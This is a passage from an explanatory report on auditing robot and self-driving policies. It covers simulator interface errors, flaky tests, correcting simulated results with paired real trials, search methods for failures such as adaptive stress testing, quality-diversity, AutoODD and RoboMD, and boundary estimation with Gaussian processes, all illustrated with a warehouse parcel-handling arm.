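A simpler explanation could be a mismatch in the interface between the policy and the simulator. The fine-tuned GR00T takes two camera views, one from the front and one from the wrist, but the interface as described supplies a single screen capture. It also multiplies every model's position commands by 0.02 m and rotation commands by 0.05 radians, whatever data the model was trained on. If a full command moved the arm 5 cm in training, it would now move the arm 2 cm, and the gripper might close well short of the object.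 This remains a hypothesis because nobody has yet compared these scales with LIBERO's. However, *ROBOGATE* suggests an action-scale mismatch as the likely reason another model, SmolVLA, collided with something in 66 of its 68 trials.

The scripted controller's perfect score shows that the robot can reach and lift the objects, but it does not test the camera images or the scaling of a model's output, because the controller uses neither. The zeros from the other six models add little evidence, because all seven models shared one interface and *ROBOGATE* describes extra training only for GR00T. According to one passage in the report, the camera was the same in both simulators, but another passage lists camera placement among the differences. The report also gives a limit of 15 seconds per trial, but the untuned GR00T averaged 64.3 seconds.

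So the evidence supports a narrow claim: this checkpoint, connected in this way, fails on these tasks. Zero out of 68 is too extreme to be bad luck. Whether the cause lies in the policy's sensitivity to a new simulator or in the wiring would take some further tests to establish:

- Run the same model code on LIBERO again. If it no longer scores about 98%, the fault is on the model's side of the connection.
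- Replay the commands from a successful LIBERO trial through the Isaac Sim interface and compare the gripper's path with the original. A path 40% as long would reveal a scaling error at once.
- Run a known-good policy through the same interface. It has to use the same cameras and the same scaling, so a scripted controller won't do. A small policy trained on demonstrations recorded in Isaac Sim would serve. If it picks up the objects, the interface works.

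The warehouse can do the last check easily. Its arm places 99.8% of cardboard parcels on the real conveyor, so it should simulate those first. A score near zero would suggest a fault in the test bench. Smaller interface errors are more dangerous, because a scaling error that lowers success from 98% to 80% looks just like a weakness in the policy.

### Tests that change their verdict

Even when a simulator is connected correctly, a policy can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with identical settings. Software engineers call such tests *flaky*. Osikowicz and colleagues ran a driving policy called TransFuser++ through 220 short scenarios in CARLA, a popular open-source simulator, and found that 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky. "No collisions with other vehicles" was among the most affected requirements. The same team's earlier paper, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous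 driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), put the share above 31%. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator with a simpler driving policy, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The policies and scenarios differed, so these results don't give a fair comparison of the simulators. A simulator can also produce perfectly repeatable results with inaccurate physics.

*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports flakiness rates from 1% to 74% across five set-ups in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. The set-up that checked only lane keeping was the least flaky. In one CARLA scenario, the car hit a cyclist on one run and missed the cyclist on another, and both runs looked realistic. In a different scenario, the car drove normally on one run and veered through a car park into a building on another.

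*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) linked the variation in CARLA to collisions and to how busy the computer was. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists arithmetic rounding, the order in which the software handles events, and delays between programs as causes of variation for a wheeled robot in the Gazebo simulator.

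Flakiness rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how many times each scenario was run. A scenario that fails with 50% probability will almost always both pass and fail at least once in ten runs, but will do so only half the time in two runs. If the failure probability is 5%, it will do so only about 40% of the time in ten runs. Because results vary between runs, testing each configuration only once also misses failures. When Amini and colleagues repeated each random test and kept the worst result, they found 12 to 888 more failures than with single runs.

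*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that it found to be flaky, which is reasonable when the aim is a clean data set. Discarding them would harm an audit, because flaky configurations tend to be close to the boundary. The auditor should instead repeat each one with several random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and use the share of failures as an estimate of f(x).

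That estimate applies only to the simulator, however, and some of its spread may not occur on the road. To find out how much, the auditor can record one run's driving commands and replay them several times with the same seed. The policy makes no decisions in these replays, so any difference in the outcome comes from the simulator. If a collision occurs in some replays but not others, moving to an idle computer or using a fixed time step may help.

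A second simulator catches errors that repeated runs cannot, such as a wrong friction model, which is wrong on every run. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reviews studies in which failures found in one driving simulator often did not recur in another. A failure that appears in both is a better candidate for an expensive real trial. But it would be a mistake to drop every failure that only one simulator produces, since the other may lack the relevant physics. Two simulators can also agree and both be wrong if they make the same simplification.

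### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Only real trials show how far a bench is from reality. They are most informative in pairs, with the auditor running the same configuration on the robot and in the simulator. SureSim, the method of Badithela and colleagues, uses a small number of pairs to correct a large number of simulated trials. With Y for a real score and S for the simulated score of the same configuration, the estimate of average real performance is

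average of S over all simulated trials + average of (Y − S) over the pairs

Suppose the warehouse simulates 1,000 random parcels and the arm succeeds with 92% of them. The warehouse then picks 60 of the 1,000 at random and runs them for real. The arm succeeds with 54 of these (90%) in the simulator and 48 (80%) on the conveyor. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 92 − 10 = 82%. The real trials alone would have given 80%. The corrected estimate is two points higher because it accounts for the 60 parcels being slightly harder than average in the simulator.

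The correction removes the simulator's bias on average however bad the simulator is, but it reduces uncertainty only if the simulator is informative. The uncertainty from the pairs depends on the variance of Y − S, which is

Var(Y) + Var(S) − 2ρ √(Var(Y) Var(S))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. If the two have equal variance, this equals 2(1 − ρ) Var(Y), so a correlation below 0.5 makes the pairs *less* informative about the average than the real scores by themselves. At 0.72 the variance falls by at most 44%.

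Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, scoring each trial from 0 to 1. With 60 paired objects, 700 further simulated ones and a correlation of 0.72, the 90% confidence interval (a range built to contain the true average at least 90% of the time) narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. Matching that precision without the simulator would have taken over 25% more effort on the robot. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the one starting position that was hard in both the simulator and reality, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulations did not help.

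These savings are modest for a carefully matched bench. The team copied the camera positions and control rate from the real robot, used the same random seeds for the policy, and averaged results over 20 simulated starts around each real one. They also tuned the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. The real trials correct for any resulting overestimate of the policy's performance, but an auditor who relied on the simulator alone should not tune the lighting this way.

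The interval's guarantee holds only if the extra simulated trials come from the same population as the real ones. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and took the extra ones from a public library of 3D models, after removing types with no real counterpart, so they met this condition only approximately. The warehouse could meet it by drawing both sets of objects from its own shipping records.

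The method also corrects an average over all parcels, which is not enough for a failure boundary. Heavy plastic parcels make up 1% of the warehouse's traffic, so 60 random pairs would include fewer than one of them on average. If the simulator handled cardboard perfectly and heavy plastic badly, the correction would barely reflect the errors on heavy plastic. Badithela and colleagues leave for future work the problem of choosing real trials where the simulator is least accurate. Until such a method exists, the warehouse needs a separate set of pairs for heavy plastic and should report the gap there apart from the overall average.

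## Searching for failures

The warehouse can easily arrange separate pairs for heavy plastic once it knows that heavy plastic is the problem. At the start of an audit, it has to choose which parcels to try first without knowing this.

### Random and evenly spread trials

The simplest method is to draw parcels at random from the warehouse's normal traffic. The arm drops 0.83% of them, so the first drop takes about 120 trials on average, and 360 trials give a 95% chance of at least one. Unlike cleverer searches, random trials also estimate F without any correction. But nearly all of the trials use cardboard parcels, and there is a 37% chance that 100 random parcels include no heavy plastic.

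The auditor can find failures much more often just by giving each of the three kinds of parcel the same number of trials. About one trial in five would then end in a drop, though this fraction would no longer estimate the failure rate in use.

For numerical variables, the equivalent is to spread the trials evenly over each variable's range. A grid with five values per variable needs 25 trials for two variables, 3,125 for five and almost ten million for ten. *Latin hypercube sampling* needs fewer. With 50 trials, it divides each variable's range into 50 bands and uses each band once, so the trials include 50 different masses and 50 different friction coefficients. A 7 × 7 grid uses 49 trials but includes only seven values of each.

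Corso and colleagues review several measures of how well a set of trials fills the space. One is *dispersion*, the radius of the largest ball that contains no trial. If the auditor has tried parcels of 1, 2, 3 and 9 kg in a range from 0 to 10 kg, the largest gap runs from 3 to 9 kg and the dispersion is 3 kg. The auditor would miss a weakness that affects only parcels between 5 and 7 kg. Dispersion is hard to compute with many variables and can be overly pessimistic, so testers sometimes average the gaps over a grid instead. Both measures depend only on where the trials were, so they can't be used to tell how the arm would have done in the gaps or whether one pass at 9 kg was luck.

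### Following the margin

Neither kind of sampling uses the results of earlier trials. An optimiser does, but it needs more than passes and failures, because a run of passes doesn't show which conditions are closer to failure. The margin, which is how far a trial was from breaking a safety rule, can show this. Suppose the gripper loses a parcel once it has slipped by 10 mm. If a 2 kg parcel slips by 1 mm and a 4 kg parcel by 4 mm, the arm passes both trials, but the margin falls from 9 mm to 6 mm, which suggests trying heavier parcels next.

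Corso and colleagues treat this as minimising a cost c(x), which falls below a set threshold exactly when the system fails. To favour likely failures, the auditor can minimise c(x) − λp(x) instead, where λ sets how much likelihood counts. Two of the standard optimisers work like this:

- *Simulated annealing* takes a random step from the current configuration. It stops if the new one is a failure. Otherwise it moves there with probability exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the rise in cost, and always moves if the cost has fallen. With β = 1, it accepts a step that raises the cost by 1 about 37% of the time, and with β = 3 only 5% of the time. Raising β gradually lets the search wander at first and settle later.
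- *CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a bell-shaped distribution over configurations. It draws a batch, tests it, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the members with the lowest cost.

Both need only a number from each trial, so they work when the simulator's internal state is hidden. But they can settle on a configuration that is merely worse than its neighbours, and the margin may steer the search away from more serious failures. If parcels slip more in bright light but the arm misses them altogether in the dark, an optimiser that follows slip will move towards brighter settings and never find the worse problem.

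Accidents that need two things to go wrong at once are hard to find. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, distinguishes a triggering condition, such as glare that hides the car ahead, from a safety-critical situation, such as driving close behind that car at speed. If each occurs independently in 1% of trials, both occur in only one trial in 10,000. An auditor who measures how late the car brakes, rather than whether it crashes, can find the glare problem without also needing the car to be following closely.

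### Adaptive stress testing

The methods described so far fix a configuration before the trial starts. In traffic, the danger often comes from events during the trial, such as a pedestrian hesitating and then speeding up while a sensor misjudges the distance. Changing six quantities at each of 100 time steps means choosing 600 numbers for a single trial, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with its length.

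In *adaptive stress testing* (AST), a second learner makes those choices. The policy under audit drives as usual while the learner controls the disturbances around it, one step at a time, and tries to cause a failure by the most probable route. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains that some failure is nearly always reachable, so a search that ignored probability would keep returning accidents no driver could avoid, such as an oncoming car swerving into your lane at the last moment.

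Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The learner set each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Its reward was

- 0 on a collision,
- −log(1 + M) for each step without one, where M measures how far the disturbance is from a typical one (for a single quantity, the number of standard deviations),
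- −10,000 − 1,000 × the remaining distance in metres, if the trial ended without a collision.

A disturbance with M = 3 carries a penalty of log 4, or about 1.4, so keeping it up for 100 steps adds up to a penalty of 139. Missing the car by 2 metres carries a penalty of 12,000. The learner therefore gains most by causing any collision, and more plausible collisions score higher. The distance term gives the learner feedback on whether it is getting closer, even before it has caused a collision.

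Koren and colleagues compared two learners, one based on tree search and one on a neural network, over three starting arrangements. Both found collisions, but the neural network found likelier ones with fewer simulator steps, although much of the difference came from small disturbances that the tree search added at every step. The driver was a short hand-written rule, not a learned policy, and it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The collisions resulted from this flaw, so the experiment shows that AST can find a known flaw in a simple system. Which collisions count as most likely also depends on the pedestrian model, which assumes that pedestrians on average walk straight on at constant speed whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues left a more realistic model for later work.

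Lee and colleagues used AST on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, to find likely near-collisions involving two or three aircraft. They also ran a differential version, which searches two simulators in parallel for cases where the new system fails and its predecessor doesn't. When a vendor updates the arm's software, a warehouse could use the same idea to look for parcels that the old version placed and the new one drops.

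The version for simulators with hidden state only needs control of the random seeds, and it returns to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there. This fails in a flaky simulator, where the same seeds may lead somewhere else, and on a real conveyor, which has no seeds to replay.

AST can also miss failures without any sign that it has. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that a learner rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to produce only likely ones and never reach a failure. The distance term prevents this at a crossing, but many failures have no obvious distance to measure. They replaced the learner with Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores intermediate states, returns to them and explores from there. It found collisions at a crossing without the distance term, in scenarios that other reinforcement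 learning methods could not solve. An auditor whose search finds no failures should run it again on a policy with a deliberate fault. If the search misses that fault too, finding no failures in the real policy is little evidence that there are none.

### Keeping failures of different kinds

An optimiser that has found one bad configuration tends to return many near-copies of it. Forty ways of dropping the same heavy plastic parcel don't help the warehouse much. *Quality-diversity search* looks for a collection of failures that differ from each other. Its best-known form, MAP-Elites, is set out in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). For the arm, it would run as follows:

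1. Choose features by which failures should differ, such as mass and reflectivity, and divide them into a grid of cells, called the archive.
2. Test some random parcels and put each in its cell, keeping only the one with the highest failure rate.
3. Pick a stored parcel at random, change it slightly and test the result.
4. If the new parcel's cell is empty, or holds a parcel that fails less often, store the new one there. Return to step 3.

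The search keeps a moderately bad parcel if nothing worse shares its cell, and a small change to that parcel may lead to a failure that no direct search would have reached. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses this approach to test how robust one walking controller is, and cites earlier work that used it to look for failures when people work alongside robot arms.

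*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies quality diversity search to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Its system, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers in the LIBERO simulator that set the positions of objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colours of the table and reflections. A repair step undoes changes that would alter the task. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the bowl has moved away, the repair step shifts the objects just enough to put the bowl next to the plate again.

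Each environment gets four runs. CMA-ES proposes new environments, and each one's score is its failure rate minus its cell's threshold, t. After each visit to a cell, if the observed failure rate is higher than t, t moves a tenth of the way towards it. In a new cell, where t is 0, an environment where three of the four runs fail scores 0.75. The next two environments in that cell with the same failure rate score 0.675 and about 0.61. The falling scores push the search towards cells it has visited less.

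Q-DEG sets the failure rate to zero if all four runs fail. Zhao and colleagues do this because they want environments near the edge of what the model can do, and because they retrain the model on its own successes, which an environment with no successes can't provide. The rule also helps an auditor, because certain failure often means that the task is impossible, for example when the camera no longer points at the table. A search that simply maximised failures would fill up with such cases. Consistent failure was common in an appendix experiment that sampled evenly over the whole permitted range. On average, 3,200 runs (800 environments) produced 0, 29 and 179 environments with mixed results for the three models, and the models failed consistently on most of the rest.

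But four runs are too few to distinguish an environment where the task is impossible from one where the policy usually fails. If the failure probability is 90%, all four runs fail 66% of the time, and Q-DEG then gives the environment no credit. That is tolerable for retraining, but a warehouse operator would want to know about these cases most of all. An auditor should therefore list them separately and check whether a person or a scripted controller can do the task there.

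The main comparison gave Q-DEG and two baselines 3,200 runs each, repeated three times per model. One baseline sampled close to the default settings, and the other used CMA-ES to maximise failures with no reward for variety. All three methods found hundreds of environments with mixed results. Q-DEG's looked more varied, judged by the distances between their embeddings from a separate image network. Q-DEG found more of these environments than plain CMA-ES for π0.5, where failures were scarcer, but no more for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT.

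Retraining was a less direct test. The table shows success rates averaged over the ordinary tasks and the held-out environments from all three searches, with the rate on ordinary tasks alone in brackets.

| Model | Before retraining | Retrained on random finds | Retrained on CMA-ES finds | Retrained on Q-DEG finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% (96.8%) | 49.4% (68.6%) | 45.5% (82.6%) | 56.1% (89.6%) |
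| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% (96.2%) | 70.1% (94.8%) | 64.8% (86.7%) | 79.2% (93.8%) |
| π0.5 | 67.2% (98.4%) | 68.7% (85.6%) | 79.1% (93.6%) | 80.9% (95.6%) |

Q-DEG scored highest on every average, though it beat CMA-ES by less than two points for π0.5. Every retrained model got worse at the ordinary tasks. Q-DEG's environments were not always harder. Before retraining, π0-FAST succeeded in 55% of runs in Q-DEG's held-out environments and 29% of runs in those from random sampling.

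Q-DEG sorts the environments in its archive by the model's internal activations, reduced to two numbers that keep about half of their variation. The warehouse has no access to those activations, so it couldn't run Q-DEG as published. It could sort environments by mass and reflectivity instead, which would make the archive easier to read, but the archive would then separate only the kinds of failure that somebody had thought of.

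### AutoODD: a language model proposes the conditions

Packers might guess that glossy parcels are trouble because they know how cameras behave. Martin and colleagues give this kind of guesswork to a language model. Their system, AutoODD, works as follows:

1. A person lists categories and the keywords allowed in each, such as weather with the options fog, snow and heavy rain.
2. The language model receives the list and a description of what the system under test is supposed to do. It picks one keyword from each category.
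3. A converter turns the resulting description into an input, such as an image, and the system passes or fails.
4. An encoder turns the description into numbers. For each category, a Gaussian process (a surrogate model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty) learns from the result.
5. In a fraction ε of the steps, a rule based on the surrogates overrides the language model's choice.
6. When the language model decides to stop, it summarises the failures in words.

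Martin and colleagues describe the override in two conflicting ways. In their account of the method, it picks the description with the highest predicted failure, weighted in the pseudocode by how likely the condition is to occur in use. In their discussion of results, it picks the description with the greatest uncertainty. The first version returns the search to areas already known to be bad, while the second directs it to areas nobody has tested. The paper also claims that the override guarantees coverage of all the inputs, which makes sense only for the uncertainty version.

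The first experiment used handwritten digits in ten colours, giving 100 combinations. A small network had to name both the digit and the colour, and the team created gaps in its training data by removing every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random digit-colour pairs. Each gap covered ten of the 100 combinations. A random search that never repeats a combination would need about 92 trials on average to find all ten, which leaves much room for improvement.

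AutoODD did best with the missing colour, less well with the missing digit, and much worse with the random pairs. Martin and colleagues conclude that it works best when failures follow a pattern. Part of the reason may be that it uses a separate surrogate for each category. With the missing digit, 7 fails in every colour and the other digits never fail, which gives the digit surrogate an obvious signal. With ten scattered pairs, an average digit fails in only one colour out of ten, and neither surrogate can represent "4, but only in green". A robot's failures may well depend on such combinations, as the failures with heavy plastic do.

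Setting ε to 0 made the audit finish sooner but removed any assurance of coverage. Letting the language model look up the uncertainty itself did clearly worse than overriding the model. Martin and colleagues suggest that the model chose inconsistently and sometimes repeated inputs.

In the second experiment, AutoODD audited AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in video. There were 1,440 possible combinations of three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather. An override guided by the surrogates found failures faster than a random override, and found many more than were found with no override. The paper reports these comparisons as curves, without success rates or counts in the text.

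AutoODD's approach is sensible, but these two tests are weak evidence for using it on a robot. The digit network and AirTrack only label images, so their outputs don't affect the images they get next. Only the digit test has a known answer to check against, and that answer is based on what was removed from training. A network that has learned "4" and "green" separately might still recognise a green 4. For AirTrack, nobody knows how many of the 1,440 combinations fail. GPT-4o generated the scenes, with real flight paths added on top, so AirTrack might fail on a generated thunderstorm but work in a real one. Some combinations are also odd, such as snow in summer or heavy rain from a clear sky. Testing a sample of the failures on real footage would help show which ones also happen in real conditions.

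### RoboMD: searching without running the robot

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) saves even more trials by searching without running the robot. It first collects a limited set of runs under varied conditions, each with camera images, a short description, and a success or failure. A network learns to map each run to a point in a 512-dimensional space, placing runs with the same outcome close together and runs with different outcomes far apart. A second learner then moves through this space, and at each point it reaches, it takes the outcome of the nearest recorded run as the result. It earns a reward for finding failures, which shrinks with distance from the recorded runs, and loses points for repeating a move. Once trained, it can rank new conditions by how likely they are to cause a failure.

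In the main test, each method was given pairs of runs, one success and one failure, and had to pick the condition more likely to cause failure. RoboMD was right 81% of the time on average across three simulated tasks. Replacing its learning algorithm, PPO, with two alternatives gave 75% and 52%. The best language model, GPT-4o with five worked examples, scored 54%, and two small image networks scored 51% and 48%. Guessing would score 50%, so most of these baselines were weak. The success-or-failure classifier that RoboMD trains while building its space would have been a more informative baseline. The comparison omits it, so it is hard to tell how much the second learner adds.

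Across 21 conditions absent from the training runs, accuracy was 61%, 68%, 74% and 80% for four combinations of task and policy. On a real robot arm, RoboMD correctly ranked four objects by difficulty, including a previously unseen loaf of bread, where random guessing would get the order right one time in 24.

Sagar and colleagues also used the ranking to choose data for retraining a policy that lifts a cube. Retraining on 1.3 GB of data from the selected failures raised its accuracy from 68% to 93%. The same amount of data from three other failures raised it to 75%, and data from all the known failures (9 GB) raised it to 85%. This is the paper's best evidence that the ranking is useful, though it covers only one policy and task.

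A failure that RoboMD predicts is unconfirmed until someone tests the policy under that condition. The recorded runs come from variations that people chose because they expected trouble, and RoboMD predicts success for conditions that look like a recorded success. For example, it would pass a wet floor that looks dry. The paper proves that such a search homes in on the boundary between success and failure, but the proof assumes that the predicted probabilities are accurate and vary smoothly, and that the search is rewarded for uncertainty. The published reward function doesn't include that reward.

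### Which search to use

| Question | Search | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fail in ordinary work, and how often? | Random trials from actual use | Hundreds of trials, more if failures are rare |
| Is there any serious weakness? | Evenly spread trials, then an optimiser | Dozens to thousands of trials, and a meaningful margin |
| Which chain of events is most likely to end badly? | Adaptive stress testing | A fast, repeatable simulator and a model of how likely each disturbance is |
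| How many different kinds of failure are there? | Quality-diversity search | Thousands of simulated runs and features to sort them by |
| Which of many named combinations fail? | A language model with surrogates, as in AutoODD | A keyword list and a believable way to produce each condition |
| Which untried conditions look worst? | A ranking learned from past runs, as in RoboMD | Labelled runs with images, and real trials to check the predictions |

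With fifty trials on the conveyor and no simulator, the warehouse should skip the learning methods, spread the first forty trials over mass, friction and material, and let the packers choose the last ten. With a simulator that can run 10,000 picks overnight, a quality-diversity search is practical, but the warehouse should first test perhaps a thousand random parcels. If the search doesn't find failures faster than random testing, or finds only the same ones, it isn't worth the added complexity.

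Whatever the search method, the auditor has to rerun each reported failure. A search that tries many configurations a few times each will pick out some that failed often only by chance. Among 800 configurations that all fail 10% of the time, about three will fail in at least three runs out of four and look like serious weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues' results show the same effect. In every environment in their random-sampling test set, the model had failed at least once in four runs, an observed failure rate of 25% or more. When they ran the original π0.5 on those environments again, it failed 22.6% of the time.

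## Estimating the boundary from passed and failed trials

After rerunning its failures, the warehouse has confirmed that the arm drops some parcels, but it doesn't know where failures begin. If a 2 kg glossy parcel passes and a 10 kg one fails, the boundary could lie anywhere in between. If only mass varies, the auditor can keep halving the gap by trying 6 kg, then 4 or 8 kg depending on the result. Five trials narrow the gap from 8 kg to 250 g, provided that each mass always gives the same result and heavier parcels are never easier.

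When friction, size and lighting also vary, the boundary is a surface, and no realistic number of trials can trace all of it directly. The auditor has to fit a surrogate model to the trials and use it to estimate the boundary.

### Inside, outside and undecided

*Level-set estimation* means finding where an unknown function lies above or below a threshold, using as few measurements as possible. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) applies it to silicon ingots for solar cells, in which manufacturers need to find the regions with too many impurities. The procedure repeatedly fits a surrogate to the results so far, labels each configuration as clearly inside the acceptable region, clearly outside it or undecided, and runs the next trial where it should help most with the undecided ones.

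The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar configurations give similar results. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how strongly the results at x and x′ go together. A common choice is ρ exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), where ρ is the variance expected before any trial and ℓ is the distance over which the similarity fades. After some trials, the prediction at a configuration x has the mean and variance

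μ(x) = m + kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹(y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k

Here y lists the results, and m is the value expected before any trial. The column vector k contains the kernel values between x and each tested configuration, and the matrix K contains the kernel values between every pair of tested configurations. I is the identity matrix, and s² is the variance between repeated trials of the same configuration. Near tested configurations, the mean moves from m towards the observed results and the variance shrinks.

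Suppose the auditor measures how far parcels slip in the gripper and wants the average slip to stay below 10 mm. Ishibashi and colleagues set m equal to the threshold, so an untested configuration is equally likely to lie on either side of it. Suppose also that the standard deviation before any trial is 4 mm, ℓ = 1 kg, s = 1 mm, and a single 2 kg parcel slips by 3 mm.

| Parcel | μ (mm) | σ (mm) | μ ± 1.96σ (mm) | Label |
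|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 to 5.3 | Inside |
| 3 kg | 6.0 | 3.2 | −0.3 to 12.3 | Undecided |
| 5 kg | 9.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 to 17.8 | Undecided |

A configuration counts as inside if the whole range μ ± 1.96σ lies below the threshold, and as outside if it all lies above. One trial is enough to classify the 2 kg configuration, but it gives little information about 3 kg and almost none about 5 kg.

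If the auditor always tests the configuration whose label is most likely to be wrong, they can get stuck testing the same one. At 3 kg the model gives an 11% chance that the average slip exceeds 10 mm, and at 5 kg a 49% chance, so the auditor would test 5 kg. If the true average at 5 kg is exactly 10 mm, the chance stays near 50% however often the auditor tests there, so they keep testing the same parcel.

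Ishibashi and colleagues accept a tolerance ε so that the search doesn't get stuck on borderline configurations. They score each configuration by the smallest of three probabilities: that the true value is above the threshold, that it is below it, and that it is more than ε/2 away from it. Repeated trials at a borderline configuration drive the third probability, and therefore the score, towards zero, so the search moves on. The final map labels each configuration as inside, outside or "within ε/2 of the threshold".

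The same scores also determine when testing can stop, which is when their sum over all the candidate configurations is at most 1%. Each score is the probability that one label is wrong, and the probability that at least one label on the map is wrong can't exceed the sum, so all the labels are correct together with probability at least 99%. This rule is demanding, because with 400 candidates the average score has to fall to 0.000025.

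The older rule stops once every configuration has a definite label. In tests on three standard mathematical functions and two silicon ingots, it usually failed to stop before the budget ran out, because noise kept a few borderline configurations undecided. The new rule, which Ishibashi and colleagues describe as conservative, stopped once the accuracy of the map had levelled off. On the mathematical functions, no method of choosing trials clearly beat the simplest one, which is to test where σ is largest.

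The 99% figure depends on three assumptions. The auditor must have a finite list of candidate configurations, the scatter between trials must follow a bell curve, and the true function must behave like one drawn from the fitted Gaussian process. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. In the experiments, the software estimated ρ, ℓ and s from the same trials, but the proof treats them as known. If the estimate of ℓ is too long, the model will have too little uncertainty about configurations on which the trials provide little information, and the stopping rule will end the audit too early.

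*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the finite list. Its rule tests the configuration with the largest value of σ / max(ε, |μ − h|), where h is the threshold. In the slip example with ε = 1 mm, this value is 0.15 at 2 kg, 0.8 at 3 kg and 4 at 5 kg. After enough trials, any one configuration has the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and undecided ones lie within 2ε of the threshold. This guarantee applies to each configuration separately, so a map whose labels are each 95% reliable could have one in twenty of them wrong.

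### Bayesian Safety Validation

Both methods assume a measured quantity with normally distributed noise, but many audits produce only passes and failures. If a Gaussian process is fitted directly to these results, with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, it can predict a failure probability of −0.2 or 1.3. Moss and colleagues therefore fit it to the *logit* of the failure probability f, log(f/(1 − f)), which can take any value, and convert the prediction back to a probability. The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so they first replace them with values such as 0.01 and 0.99, which have logits of −4.6 and +4.6.

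Their method, Bayesian Safety Validation, picks three trials per round, each by a different rule, and then refits the model. Writing f̂ for the predicted failure probability, σ̂ for its uncertainty and t for the round, the rules are:

1. *Explore.* Test where σ̂(x) p(x)^(1/αt) is largest, which favours uncertain configurations that are common in use.
2. *Refine the boundary.* Test where [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 σ̂(x)] p(x)^(1/αt) is largest. The product f̂(1 − f̂) peaks at f̂ = 0.5.
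3. *Sample failures.* Draw a configuration at random from the operating distribution p, restricted to the region where f̂ + 0.1 σ̂ is at least 0.5.

The exponent 1/(αt) makes the search begin with common configurations and spread to rarer ones later. With α = 1, a configuration 100 times rarer than another gets 1% of the other's weight in round 1, 63% in round 10 and 95% in round 100.

Moss and colleagues first tried Bayesian Safety Validation on three invented two-variable problems with known answers. It reached a stable estimate of the overall failure rate F in under 1,000 trials on every problem, and in about 100 on two of them. Ordinary random sampling and an adaptive variant of it each had 252,500 trials per run.

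A more informative comparison kept the same Gaussian process and changed only how the trials were chosen. The alternatives were four designs fixed in advance (a Latin hypercube, a grid, uniform random points and a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly). Each run used 999 trials.

| Shape of the failure region | Error in F, three rules | Error in F, fixed designs | Map mislabelled, three rules | Map mislabelled, fixed designs |
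|---|---|---|---|---|
| One curved region | 0.7% | 26–58% | 0.02% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Two squares | 0.7% | 17–27% | 0% | 0.7–1.1% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.1% | 0.3–10% | 0.2% | 1.0–1.4% |

The maps from the fixed designs were about 99% correct, but their estimates of F were still off by up to 58%. In the problem with one curved region, failures are very rare in use, so F depends almost entirely on the short stretch of boundary closest to the common configurations. A small error there hardly changes the map's overall accuracy. An auditor who reports "99% of configurations classified correctly" should therefore also report where the errors are, especially how many lie near the boundary on the side labelled safe.

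Another experiment on the two squares tested the rules separately and in combination, with five runs of 90 trials for each option. Boundary refinement alone had an error in F of 94%, which Moss and colleagues attribute to concentrating on one failure region. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, and all three rules together had 3.6%. Adding the third rule did not improve the map. Exploration with boundary refinement labelled 98.0% of it correctly, exploration alone 97.9%, and all three rules 97.8%. These differences are too small to rank the options after five runs, but they are consistent with Ishibashi and colleagues' finding that testing where uncertainty is greatest is hard to improve on when trials are few. The larger advantage in the table was measured with 999 trials.

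For their real application, Moss and colleagues tested the neural network that detects runways, using images from the X-Plane flight simulator. Their deliberate search found 571 missed runways in 999 images. The estimate of F settled at 0.58% after just over 400 images. At that rate, a random sample of 999 approaches would have contained only about six misses.

Nobody knows the detector's true failure rate, so this experiment can't show that 0.58% is accurate. The estimate also depends on an assumed operating distribution, in which the glide slope averages 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Drawing 5,000 random approaches from that distribution in the simulator would check the estimate with fairly little computation. If the estimate is right, about 29 of them should contain a missed runway, and a count of 10 or 60 would reveal a serious error.

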